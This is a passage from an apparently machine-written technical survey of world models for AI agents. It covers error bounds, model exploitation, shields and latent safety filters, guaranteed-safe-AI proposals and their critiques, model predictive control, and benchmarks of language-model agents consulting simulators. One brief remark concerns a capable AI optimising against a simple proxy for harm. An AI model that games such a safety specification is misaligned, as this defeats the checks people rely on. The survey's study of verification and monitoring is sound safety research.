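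Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the original limit is far too pessimistic for long horizons. The usual proof adds a fresh error of d at every step, even after the predicted and true states have nothing left in common. Lobel and Parr instead track the *overlap*, the share of probability that the model and the environment place on the same states. Each step keeps at least a fraction 1 − d of the overlap, so at least (1 − d)ᵗ remains after t steps. With d = 0.01 and t = 50, this is the same 61% as before. Adding up the steps gives

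|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d))

| Discount factor γ | Highest possible value | One-step error d | Original limit | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.05 | 495 | 83 |

The original limit of 495 is useless, because no policy there can be worth more than 100.

Lobel and Parr also prove that no smaller limit is possible. Their example amounts to a machine that earns 1 per step while it runs. In one version it never breaks, and in the other it breaks with probability d at each step and earns nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, the machine is worth 100 in the first version and about 50 in the second. A model that leaves out a 1% chance of breaking per step can therefore predict about twice the real value.

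Both limits depend on the error in the worst state, but developers usually know only the average error on recorded data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the lemma that uses the average error. This version adds a term for how much the policy differs from the one that collected the data, which can be large when a planner proposes something new. According to the survey, some methods keep their rollouts in a learned model below ten steps because of the squared growth.

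### When a model reverses a ranking

Choosing among plans requires only a correct ranking, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) accordingly defines model exploitation as a reversed ranking. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π in the environment and Ĵ(π) its expected return in the model. The model is *exploitable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

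The grid robot's dry-floor model meets this definition, because it ranks the direct route above the detour.

The model with a 5% chance of sliding ranks those two routes correctly but puts another pair in the wrong order. Suppose the robot drives up and down three times before taking the detour. It reaches the charger on the tenth step, for a return of 0.9⁹ × 10 = 3.87. The model values the direct route at 4.05 and so ranks it above this longer one, although the direct route is worse in the environment. The mistake does no harm if the planner also considers the ordinary detour, which is the best of the three routes in both the model and the environment.

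The paper's main theorem is that such reversals are almost unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies. It has several conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent can reach every state.
- For at least one policy in the set, the set also contains every policy with slightly different action probabilities.
- Neither the model nor the environment gives all the policies the same value.
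- The model and the environment don't rank all the policies identically.

Under these conditions, a model either ranks every pair of policies correctly or reverses the order of at least one pair. It can't err only by treating unequal policies as equal.

The proof uses small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If some change raises the return in the environment but lowers it in the model, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the set, the model and the environment agree on every small improvement. A policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so this agreement extends from a small region to all policies, and the two rankings are the same.

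The theorem still applies when the agent is restricted to good policies, because it also covers the set of all policies within some margin of the best, however small. But if the margin is measured in real-environment returns, choosing the wrong one of two such policies can lose no more than the margin. The theorem proves that reversals exist but puts no lower limit on their size.

The paper's title is also slightly too strong, because an imperfect model can still rank policies correctly. In one of the paper's illustrations, the model's probabilities are a mix of 70% true probabilities and 30% uniform guessing. The model still correctly ranks every policy in the family that the illustration considers.

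The theorem also doesn't apply to a finite list, such as 300 sampled plans, and a model may well rank all of those correctly. The paper finds no simple condition that settles the finite case. Its counterexample is a task with three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order.

### The safe horizon

Since tiny reversals rarely matter, the paper also considers a tolerance e. A reversal now counts only if the environment prefers one policy by more than e and the model prefers the other by more than e. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal exists in any set of policies if the effective horizon is at most

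H = [(1 + e) + √((1 − e)² + 4e/d)] / 2

The derivation uses Lobel and Parr's limit on the model's error for each policy. If one policy is better than another by more than e in the model but worse by more than e in reality, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2e, so at least one error must exceed e. This can't happen when the limit is e or less, and H is the horizon at which the limit equals e.

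| Tolerated reversal e | H at d = 0.01 | H at d = 0.001 | H at d = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 10.6 | 32.2 |
| 1 | 11 | 32.6 | 101 |
| 10 | 37.4 | 105.6 | 321.8 |

For e = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√d. Making the model 100 times more accurate therefore extends the safe horizon only about ninefold, from 11 to 101.

With a tolerance of 1, the agent can still lose as much as 2. The model may overestimate the worse of two policies by 1 and underestimate the better one by 1, giving them nearly equal values when they really differ by 2. This fits Lobel and Parr's result that planning in an inaccurate model loses at most twice the limit on the value error.

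The requirement is also much stricter than many decisions need. The grid robot's rewards range from −100 to 10, so the tolerance has to be scaled by 110. To rule out a reversal as large as the one in the dry-floor model, d would have to be below about 0.02 percentage points. Yet the robot chooses correctly between its two routes even if the model understates the chance of sliding by 8 points. The guarantee has to hold for every pair of policies and the worst arrangement of errors, so the robot may still choose well with a model that doesn't meet the requirement.

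The result assumes finitely many states, which is a serious limitation for robots. If a neural network predicts that a block will stop at 10.0 centimetres and the block stops at 10.1, the predicted and true outcomes don't overlap. The one-step error d is then 1, its maximum, and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + e. Predicting that the block would pass through a wall would give the same d, even though that prediction is much further from the truth.

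The result also assumes that the agent knows the current state, so it doesn't cover a robot that can't tell whether the floor is wet. A test on held-out records can't establish d, the worst error over all states and actions, because the worst case may not be in those records. Finally, the result assumes that the model and the environment share a reward function, so it doesn't cover harms that the rewards leave out, such as contaminated salad.

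### What repeated rollouts establish

For a plan that could do serious damage, the agent needs an upper bound on the chance of failure as well as a ranking of plans. If the simulator includes randomness, the agent can run the plan many times and count the failures. If the simulated failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So if 300 fresh runs all succeed, the simulated failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

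If a plan passes all n independent runs in a simulator, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate in that simulator is roughly 3/n. That limit is about 1% after 300 runs and about 0.1% after 3,000. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise it from 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the agent chose the plan before seeing the results. Suppose it runs 100 plans 300 times each, and each plan has a 1% failure rate. Any particular plan has only a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 runs, but if the results are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one plan will. Keeping 95% confidence for whichever plan the agent picks requires dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among all 100 plans, which leaves 0.05% for each. Passing all 300 runs then shows only that a plan's failure rate is below about 2.5%. The agent can restore the 1% limit by choosing a plan and then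 running it another 300 times with new random numbers, provided it passes every run.

Repeating the same check adds no information with a model such as DINO-WM, which returns only one outcome for each action. Developers can vary the starting state or an uncertain quantity such as friction, but the failure rate then depends on the range they chose.

All of these limits apply to the simulated failure rate. If the model's one-step error is d, the real failure rate over T steps can be higher by up to T × d. For a plan of 20 steps and a one-step error of 0.001, this is 2 percentage points, so a simulated limit of 1% becomes a real limit of 3%. More rollouts can't remove those 2 points, so even 30,000 runs without a failure would only lower the real limit to about 2.01%.

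The agent also needs evidence for the value of d. If the model predicts a single outcome for an action, it takes about 3,000 real trials without a mismatch to show with 95% confidence that the prediction is wrong at most once in 1,000 times. Those trials cover only one action in one state, and nobody can run them for an irreversible action.

The same arithmetic applies to real-world tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is a little too confident, since a car with exactly that rate has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, and the 95% upper confidence limit is about three failures per million miles. The paper also notes that the result may no longer hold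 if people start to drive more aggressively around such cars.

### Blocking actions before failure becomes unavoidable

Rollouts cover a sample of possible futures and can miss a rare one. *Reachability analysis* covers all the futures that the model allows. It finds every state from which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding a failure. In a small environment with finitely many states, it works like this:

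1. Mark every failure state as unsafe.
2. In each remaining state, block every action that could lead to an unsafe state.
3. If this blocks all the actions in a state, mark that state as unsafe too.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The pit on the robot's grid is unsafe. The procedure blocks "down" and "right" on the centre square, and the moves into the pit from the squares on either side. Every square still has at least one permitted action, so the procedure ends. The robot can still take the detour.

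A *shield* enforces such a result while the agent runs. Alshiekh and colleagues proposed shields for reinforcement learning in 2018, in two forms. The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before each choice, or it can replace the agent's chosen action only if that action is unsafe. Either way, the guarantee comes from the shield, so it holds even if the agent is a neural network that nobody understands.

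A shield can also work with a much simpler model than a planner needs. It can block "right" on the wet square if its model includes the possibility that the robot might slide, even without the exact probability. But if the model leaves out the wet patch, the shield will let the robot cross.

The method extends to continuous motion. The robot on the wet floor needs 1.02 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. If it is moving at that speed 0.9 metres from a wall, it hasn't crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. If it makes a decision every tenth of a second, it travels 0.2 metres between decisions. At 1.3 metres from the wall, it may drive on, because it will still be 1.1 metres away at the next decision. At 1.1 metres, driving on would take it to 0.9, so the filter brakes and the robot stops 8 centimetres from the wall.

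Computing the full set of unsafe states becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. A system with ten variables, each divided into 100 values, has 10²⁰ states. A *predictive safety filter* avoids this by examining only the agent's current situation. Before each action, the filter searches for a short backup plan that leads from the resulting state to a known safe state, such as standing still. If it finds one, it allows the action and stores the plan. If it doesn't, it changes the action or carries out the backup plan stored at the previous step.

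The filter allows an action only when a backup plan exists, so the agent always has a way to reach safety, even though each search covers only a few steps. This holds only if the model's error over those steps stays within the filter's margin. If a robot slides further than the margin, for example, its stored backup plan may no longer work.

### Safety filters on learned latent states

*When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that classical reachability methods assume that people know the dynamics and can define failure exactly. Neither assumption is usually true for a robot that sees through a camera, so researchers have started to run reachability analysis inside learned models.

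*AnySafe* (2025) describes the two parts of such a *latent safety filter*. One is a value function, V, that estimates how close the robot is to a failure it can't avoid. The other is a policy that steers it away. Training uses the world model's predictions in place of the real environment. In its basic form, the equation that V has to satisfy is

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a)) }

Here z is the latent state, f(z, a) is the next state the model predicts after action a, and ℓ(z) is a safety margin that is negative when a failure occurs. The value V of a state is the lowest margin on the safest path from it. For the robot moving at 2 metres per second, 0.9 metres from the wall on a wet floor, the margin is 0.9 but V is about −0.1, because the robot would overshoot by 12 centimetres even under full braking. The filter accepts the planner's action if V stays above a threshold in the predicted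 next state, and otherwise hands control to the steering policy.

*AnySafe* also lets a user change what counts as failure by supplying an image of a situation to avoid. The filter adapts to the image without retraining because every image in the model's dataset served as a possible constraint during training.

A learned filter lacks the exact method's guarantee. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), the filter can accept an action that leads to failure, and it can only distinguish situations that the encoder represents differently. If the encoder discards the shine of a wet floor, wet and dry floors have the same latent state. The filter must then brake early on both, which wastes time on dry floors, or late on both, which causes crashes on wet ones.

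The paper compares three ways to get safety information into the filter. Developers can train a classifier on an existing latent state, but the classifier can't recover information the encoder has lost. They can add safety labels when they train the world model, so the planner and the filter share a latent state that also predicts safety. Or they can train a separate encoder on the safety labels alone and leave the world model unchanged.

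Errors in the model's predictions also cause errors in V. *When World Models Lie* deals with this by comparing each prediction with what then happens. Its filter uses the observed errors to build a set of states the robot might be in, and takes the lowest value of V in that set. The set grows when predictions have been poor, which makes the filter more conservative. This should work well for errors that build up gradually, such as those from a worn tyre. It can't help if the first large error is fatal, because the set won't have grown beforehand.

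Researchers have begun to test these filters on real machines. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) uses one to keep a Unitree G1 humanoid away from obstacles. The filter runs on an external graphics card and sends commands to the robot's own walking controller. The paper compares filters that use a camera, a laser scanner or both, with a one-metre boundary around each obstacle.

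*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, argues that a model's predictive accuracy alone doesn't guarantee safety, because unsafe decisions can also start with a bad sensor reading, a faulty memory, the wrong score for an outcome or a command that the robot carries out badly.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose making such checks a general safety standard for powerful AI systems. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts. A world model also describes what is uncertain. A *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a reliable limit on the probability that it doesn't. People can audit all three without understanding how the AI system works inside.

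The proposal ranks the options for each of its parts. For the world model, the levels range from 0 (no world model) to 5 (the specification must hold in every possible world). A trained black-box simulator is level 1, and a causal model fully audited by human experts is level 3. Programs written by a language model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check them.

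Verifiers are rated from level 0 to level 10. Ad hoc tests are level 1, and tests with randomised conditions are level 3. Only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees, and at level 10 the proof is short enough for people to read. Running 300 varied rollouts in a latent world model is roughly level 3 verification, and the model itself is roughly level 1 on a separate scale for world models.

The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, as described earlier. If a policy provably meets the specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues put the policy's chance of meeting the specification in reality at (1 − ε)ⁿ or more. For 20 steps and ε = 0.001, this is about 98%, which agrees with the 2 percentage points that T × d adds.

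The specification may be as hard to write as the model. People can write rules about collisions and lawful driving for a self-driving car, but nobody has a precise definition of harmful advice for a chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a simple substitute for "harm" may work in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system optimises against it.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests that agents could build models suitable for proofs as they learn. The agent would keep a symbolic summary alongside its predictive model and measure the error between the two. The verifier would run on the summary. The paper is a research agenda that draws on separate results, each covering part of the idea.

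### The objection that a proof covers only the model

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that no available model captures the physical world well enough for those proofs to guarantee what happens in it. For example, engineers verified that the software on the Perseverance rover's Mars lander wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the craft would land. Dickson cites figures that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

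Dickson also doubts that anyone could model the most serious threats. Predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the human body, with its 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. Every other safety method also relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. And if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then accurate enough models must be possible.

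The last answer is the weakest, because a verifier needs a better model than an attacker does. The verifier has to rule out harm from any plan it approves, while the attacker only has to make one plan work. The AI system's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't audit.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Dickson by one of the proposal's authors, accepts that guarantees are about a model but argues that the model doesn't have to be exact. It only has to be a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen, and possibly more. For the braking robot, such a model might allow any friction coefficient of at least 0.2. A plan that leaves 1.02 metres to stop from 2 metres per second is then safe on every floor in that range.

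The reply applies the same idea to viruses. A verifier could check each protein in the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells, instead of simulating a body. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds considers biological modelling of this kind far beyond the state of the art, and mentions that the function of much human RNA is still unknown.

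The disagreement is mainly about whether a model can be both sound and useful. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the claim that it can "risible". The braking robot illustrates the difficulty. If the floor might be icy (a friction coefficient of 0.05), the robot needs about 4 metres to stop from the same speed, so the filter would hardly let it move in a kitchen. If the builders exclude ice to make the robot useful, the guarantee holds only if the floor is never icy. That assumption is easier to justify in a warehouse with controlled floors than in a street.

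The reply adds a *runtime monitor*, which compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a cautious backup controller when they differ. The verifier then only has to prove that the backup could still recover from wherever the main system will be a step or two later. This is much easier than proving the main system is safe indefinitely. The approach resembles a predictive safety filter.

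A guarantee holds only while the model is right, and monitoring tests whether it is. The same commenter likes monitoring but thinks a real guarantee would make it pointless, which seems mistaken for that reason. However, monitoring helps only if the error shows up while the backup can still act. For example, an unexpected result after a database deletion comes too late.

The reply also concedes that the approach isn't suitable for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. It recommends the approach for areas that science already understands well, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

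### A British programme moves towards software

Dalrymple designed the largest attempt to put the proposal into practice, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

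In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million machine learning project within the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that several AI models in a row had exceeded expectations, so the necessary abilities would probably arrive without the project. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of physical applications, although projects from the first round continue. On the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA says it dropped the second round because AI had advanced faster than projected and developers had made high-risk systems openly available after all.

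Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, has moved the £18 million to open-source tools for modelling and proof, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break the results.

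Physical systems remain a later goal, but because of the change of course, the programme has not yet tested the original idea where Dickson's objection is strongest. Software is an easier case because the proof can cover the code that runs. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which a formally verified operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks, including on a helicopter that carries a crew. A proof about code still assumes that the computer behaves as its designers intended, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by interfering with the hardware.

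## Getting an agent to consult the model and act on the result

A plan that passes a check can still fail, so an agent can limit the damage by carrying out only part of the plan before observing again. The agent also has to consult the model at the right moments and use the result sensibly, which language-model agents often fail to do.

### Planning again after every step

The standard method is *model predictive control* (MPC), the modern form of the predictive control that refineries adopted in the 1970s. At each time step, the controller measures the state, finds the best plan over a limited horizon, and applies only the first action before measuring and planning again (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

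Suppose a robot is 1.3 metres from its charger. Its world model predicts that a command to move u metres brings it exactly u metres closer. The planner looks three moves ahead and minimises the sum of the squared distances left after each move and the squared lengths of the moves. The move lengths are included because longer moves use more energy. The best plan is to move 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 metres. But the wheels slip, and the robot covers only 75% of each commanded distance.

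| Move | Distance left (m) | New plan (m) | Predicted distance after first move (m) | Actual distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.80, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.43, 0.16, 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.23, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.12, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

If the robot carried out the whole first plan without checking its position, it would stop 0.40 metres from the charger. With replanning, it is 0.20 metres away after the same number of moves and keeps getting closer. Replanning corrects only the robot's position, so the model is just as wrong at move 4 as at move 1. To correct the model as well, the robot could compare the 0.6 metres it moved with the 0.8 metres it commanded, and scale its predictions by 0.75.

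How far an agent looks ahead is separate from how many actions it takes before replanning. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, notes that standard model predictive control (MPC) applies one action before replanning, however far it looks ahead. Taking several actions before replanning saves computation, but the agent then relies on its predictions for longer.

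*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) measures how quickly this reliance causes failures. Its agent, Agima, is a single model that proposes an action, generates a picture of the result, and uses that picture to choose the next action. The researchers trained it on easy versions of four tasks and tested it on harder ones. The table gives the percentage of tasks it solved:

| Actions between real observations | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze | Pushing a block |
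|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 84 | 62 | 42 |
| 3 | 53 | 38 | 59 | 24 |
| 5 | 40 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| 10 | 15 | 7 | 21 | 9 |
| No new observations | 19 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Success in Pacman fell by more than half when Agima received the real screen only every third move. With five moves between observations, replacing its predicted pictures with correct ones raised success from 37% to 81% in Pacman but only from 40% to 43% in Sokoban. Wrong predictions therefore caused most of the Pacman failures, but Agima failed at Sokoban more than half the time even with correct pictures.

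### When to stop, and what to fall back on

An agent that compares observations with predictions needs a rule for how large a difference matters. Suppose the errors in a robot's position predictions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. If the robot stops whenever the error exceeds 4 centimetres, it will stop unnecessarily about 46 times in 1,000 moves. With a limit of 6 centimetres, it will do so about 3 times, but it will also miss more small faults. A web agent can't compare whole pages, because advertisements and timestamps change constantly. It should compare the facts its plan depends on, such as the price and the delivery address.

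Like the runtime monitors described earlier, replanning helps only if the error shows up in time. The grid robot with the dry-floor model drives right and arrives on the centre square, as predicted. The monitor detects no difference, the new plan is to drive right again, and the robot has a 10% chance of sliding into the pit. If the first action is irreversible, replanning can't help, so the agent needs a correct check beforehand or a backup.

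Replanning can also lead an agent into a dead end if each plan covers only a few steps. Control engineers guard against this with *recursive feasibility*, which means that if the controller can find an acceptable plan now, it can find one at every later step. According to the textbook, replanning doesn't provide this automatically.

*SDC-Based Model Predictive Control* (2025) shows the usual construction for a quadrotor drone. Every plan must end in a set of states where a simple backup controller can keep the drone indefinitely. If a new search fails, the drone can finish the old plan and then switch to that controller. This works much like the stored backup plan of a predictive safety filter.

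The basic proof assumes a perfect model. *Network Epidemic Control via Model Predictive Control* (2026) states this assumption and then gives a version of the proof that allows for forecast errors up to a known limit.

When a software agent can't proceed as planned, it often stops and asks a person, but stopping isn't always safe. An agent that stops halfway through restructuring a database may leave it unusable. It should make the change as a single transaction that the database can cancel, or write and test the commands to undo the change before it starts.

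### Agents with an exact copy of the environment

In MPC, the program consults the model at every step, but language-model agents can often choose whether to consult it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine language models used this choice in four tasks: crossing a frozen lake, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. At each step, the agent could send an action either to the task environment or to an exact copy of it. Because the copy gave accurate results, any harm from using it must have come from how the agent used it or from the rules of the experiment, not from model error.

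Access to the copy lowered average success for six of the nine language models, raised it for two and left one unchanged. The changes ranged from a loss of 8 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick to a gain of 2 for GPT-5-mini, although the paper's summary gives the largest loss as 5%. Maverick also simulated at least once in 99.6% of cases, the highest share of any model. The lowest share was 7%, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GPT-5 simulated in 21% of cases, and its success on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89%.

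The paper's most quoted figure, that some agents consulted the model in under 1% of cases, comes from five of the nine language models on a second set of tasks. These tasks were questions about images, and the world model was a video generator instead of an exact copy. Consulting it so rarely may have been reasonable, since using it barely changed their accuracy.

Across both sets, Qian and colleagues estimate that agents misused about 15% of the predictions. In the agent tasks, some agents kept repeating the same actions or replanned without making progress. Others simulated only one option, or overrode the result with their own reasoning. When the researchers required agents to simulate before acting, average success fell on all four tasks, more than it did when simulation was optional.

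Part of the loss may come from the published procedure, in which a simulated action counts toward the agent's step limit just as a real one does. An agent that simulates a lot therefore has fewer steps left to finish the task. Agents that made more calls also succeeded less often, but this may partly be because they made more calls on harder problems. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use a copy better.

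### A required forecast on 144 simulated days

*DynaDrive-Bench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current language models in November 2026 as agents that manage a person's driving for a day in a simulated city. The agent decides when to leave, which route to take, and where to park or refuel. On one day, it has to take the user and an elderly parent to a 13:30 hospital appointment, add a supermarket stop that the user requests on the way, and get home by 15:30 with enough fuel for the next day. The agent can look up forecasts, but it learns of a crash only when the car is within about 1.5 kilometres of it.

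A day scores zero if the agent leaves an errand undone, doesn't bring everyone home, or arrives without enough energy for the next day's drive. Otherwise, the score depends on the day's cost G, which combines time, lateness and money. The benchmark compares it with G*, the cost of a strong plan made with full knowledge of that day:

score = 100 × 2^(−10 × (G/G* − 1))

A day that costs no more than the reference, G*, scores 100, and every extra 10% of cost halves the score. GPT-6 Sol completed 143 of the 144 days, but its median day cost 11% more than the reference, which gives a score of about 47.

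A fixed plan based on the forecast looked feasible on all 144 days but completed only 113 of them when the simulator ran it. A rule-based planner that replanned with live data completed 125. Hu and colleagues also compared each detour that an agent took after a crash alert with staying on the original route, which was possible because the simulator can replay the same day exactly. GPT-6 Sol's detours were faster in 23 cases and slower in 23, so a surprise is a good reason to compare plans again but not necessarily to change them.

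Their method, SimAct, requires this comparison. The agent proposes up to four plans, and SimAct runs each one to the end of the day in a copy of the city that contains only what the agent could know at that point. SimAct then reports the predicted lateness, waiting, spending and remaining energy for each plan, and recommends the cheapest one that completes the day. The agent has to simulate before its first action and after every interruption or rejected action. It may choose a different plan from the recommended one, but it can't easily give up while a simulated plan still works.

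| Language model | Score alone | Score with SimAct | On-time appointments alone | On-time appointments with SimAct | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.3 | 62.5 | 95% | 77% | × 3.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 50.7 | 59.7 | 93% | 75% | × 1.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.2 | 53.5 | 72% | 71% | × 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39.3 | 53.1 | 89% | 77% | × 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 96% | 71% | × 3.3 |
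| GPT-6 Luna | 27.5 | 44.3 | 72% | 71% | × 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 29.6 | 37.5 | 71% | 82% | × 1.9 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 15.1 | 30.9 | 63% | 79% | × 1.7 |

The average score rose from 34.6 to 48.2, and every agent improved. The number of days that failed only because the car came home with too little energy fell from 94 to 17 across all eight agents. Some of that gain may be possible without SimAct. In a separate test on three agents that didn't use it, a one-sentence reminder about the energy reserve cut such failures by 40–68%.

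The agents used 1.7 to 3.3 times as many input tokens, and Opus 5.5 also wrote about 12 times as many output tokens. Six of the eight agents arrived on time for fewer appointments. This follows from the scoring formula, which counts a minute of lateness as 2.4 minutes of driving and a minute of waiting at the door as 1.5. Even the reference plans were on time for only 66% of appointments. A user who must never be late needs a firm limit on lateness, because a plan can score well overall and still include late arrivals.

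Several variants help to separate the parts of SimAct:

| Version | GPT-6 Sol | GLM-5.3-Flash | Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 50.7 | 40.2 | 36.4 | 29.6 | 27.5 |
| Agent predicts the results itself | – | – | – | 24.1 | 34.0 |
| Simulator without a recommendation | – | – | – | 32.2 | 41.2 |
| Full SimAct | 59.7 | 53.5 | 44.6 | 37.5 | 44.3 |
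| Agent must follow the recommendation | 40.6 | 51.1 | 44.7 | 39.4 | 39.3 |

When the agents wrote their own forecasts, DeepSeek's score fell and Luna's rose by less than half as much as with full SimAct. Forcing GPT-6 Sol to follow the recommendation cut its score to 40.6, 10 points below its score without a simulator, because its own choice of departure time was better than the forecast's. The other four agents still did much better than without simulation when they had to follow the recommendation, and two of them did about as well as when it was only advice. Each version ran only once on the full set of days. In repeated runs on 60 days, an agent's score varied by up to 6 points, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

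SimAct ranks plans by the same cost that determines the score, an advantage that a real agent might lack. When the simulator ranked plans without the cost weights, three agents kept a little over half of their average gain, but DeepSeek gained only 0.7 points. As in the power-grid experiments, the check and the test also use the same simulator, so the forecasts are better than they would be in a real city.

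The contrast with Qian's results probably has several causes. SimAct's agents are newer, they compare whole plans instead of single actions, and simulating doesn't use up any of the simulated day. SimAct also controls when they must simulate and summarises the results as a recommendation.

### Learning when and how far to look ahead

Developers can also train an agent to decide when to simulate. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small predictor to a language-model agent. Before each action, the predictor sets the number of steps to simulate, and if that number is zero, the agent acts immediately.

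Expert recordings don't show how far the expert looked ahead, so the training method has to work out a suitable k for each recorded action. It gives the agent simulated futures of different lengths and measures how likely each one makes the expert's action. It then picks the k with the highest value of

log p(expert's action | state, k simulated steps) − λk

where λ is a penalty for each simulated step. Suppose the log-probabilities for zero to three steps are −1.20, −0.70, −0.40 and −0.35, and λ = 0.1. The totals are −1.20, −0.80, −0.60 and −0.65, so the label is two steps. The third step makes the expert's action slightly more likely, but not by enough to justify its cost. After learning from these labels, the agent practises with reinforcement learning, where every simulated step reduces its reward.

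With the small language model Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 88.6% of household tasks in ALFWorld. Without the final reinforcement learning stage it completed 71.4%, compared with 70.7% for an agent that only imitated experts and never simulated. Reinforcement learning therefore produced almost all of the gain, but it trained the agent's actions as well as its lookahead, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing when to simulate. When the agent always simulated a fixed number of steps, raising that number increased success at first and then reduced it as prediction errors built up. Letting the agent vary how far it looked ahead worked better and used fewer tokens.

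Agima learned something similar through reinforcement learning that rewarded only success. After training, it imagined one plan first and tried another only if the first appeared to fail. It also examined alternatives more often at moves that could make a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable.

### Rehearsing tool calls

In *MCP-Cosmos*, Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026) tested simulation on 24 tasks that need tools from two or three servers. The agent first tries out its tool calls on a language model that makes up each tool's response. It then selects a plan and carries it out with the real tools, without revising it. The comparison agent calls only the real tools and reads each response before choosing the next call.

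With gpt-oss-120b as the planner, the comparison agent made about 7 calls per task, and 78% of them succeeded. The rehearsing agents made between 1.5 and 2.8 calls per task, all successful, but they scored only 31.4 to 38.5 for fulfilling the user's request, compared with 46.8 for the comparison agent. With a stronger planner, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rehearsing agents scored 41.6 to 51.0, compared with 66.6.

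A tool call can succeed without helping the user. Suppose an agent must look up a customer's number and use it to find an order. A simulated response can show that the lookup returns a number, but not which number. An agent that fixes its whole plan beforehand has to guess the number, while an agent that reads the real response can use the correct one. Rehearsal also used more tokens with gpt-oss-120b, between 83,000 and 302,000 per task compared with 50,000 without rehearsal.

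Ganapavarapu and Patel leave write operations and destructive tools to future work, so their results don't show whether simulating calls first prevents serious damage. Preventing such damage would matter more than a lower score on ordinary requests. An agent should usually call the real tool for harmless lookups, then simulate any risky call that depends on the answer.

### Does training on prediction improve action?

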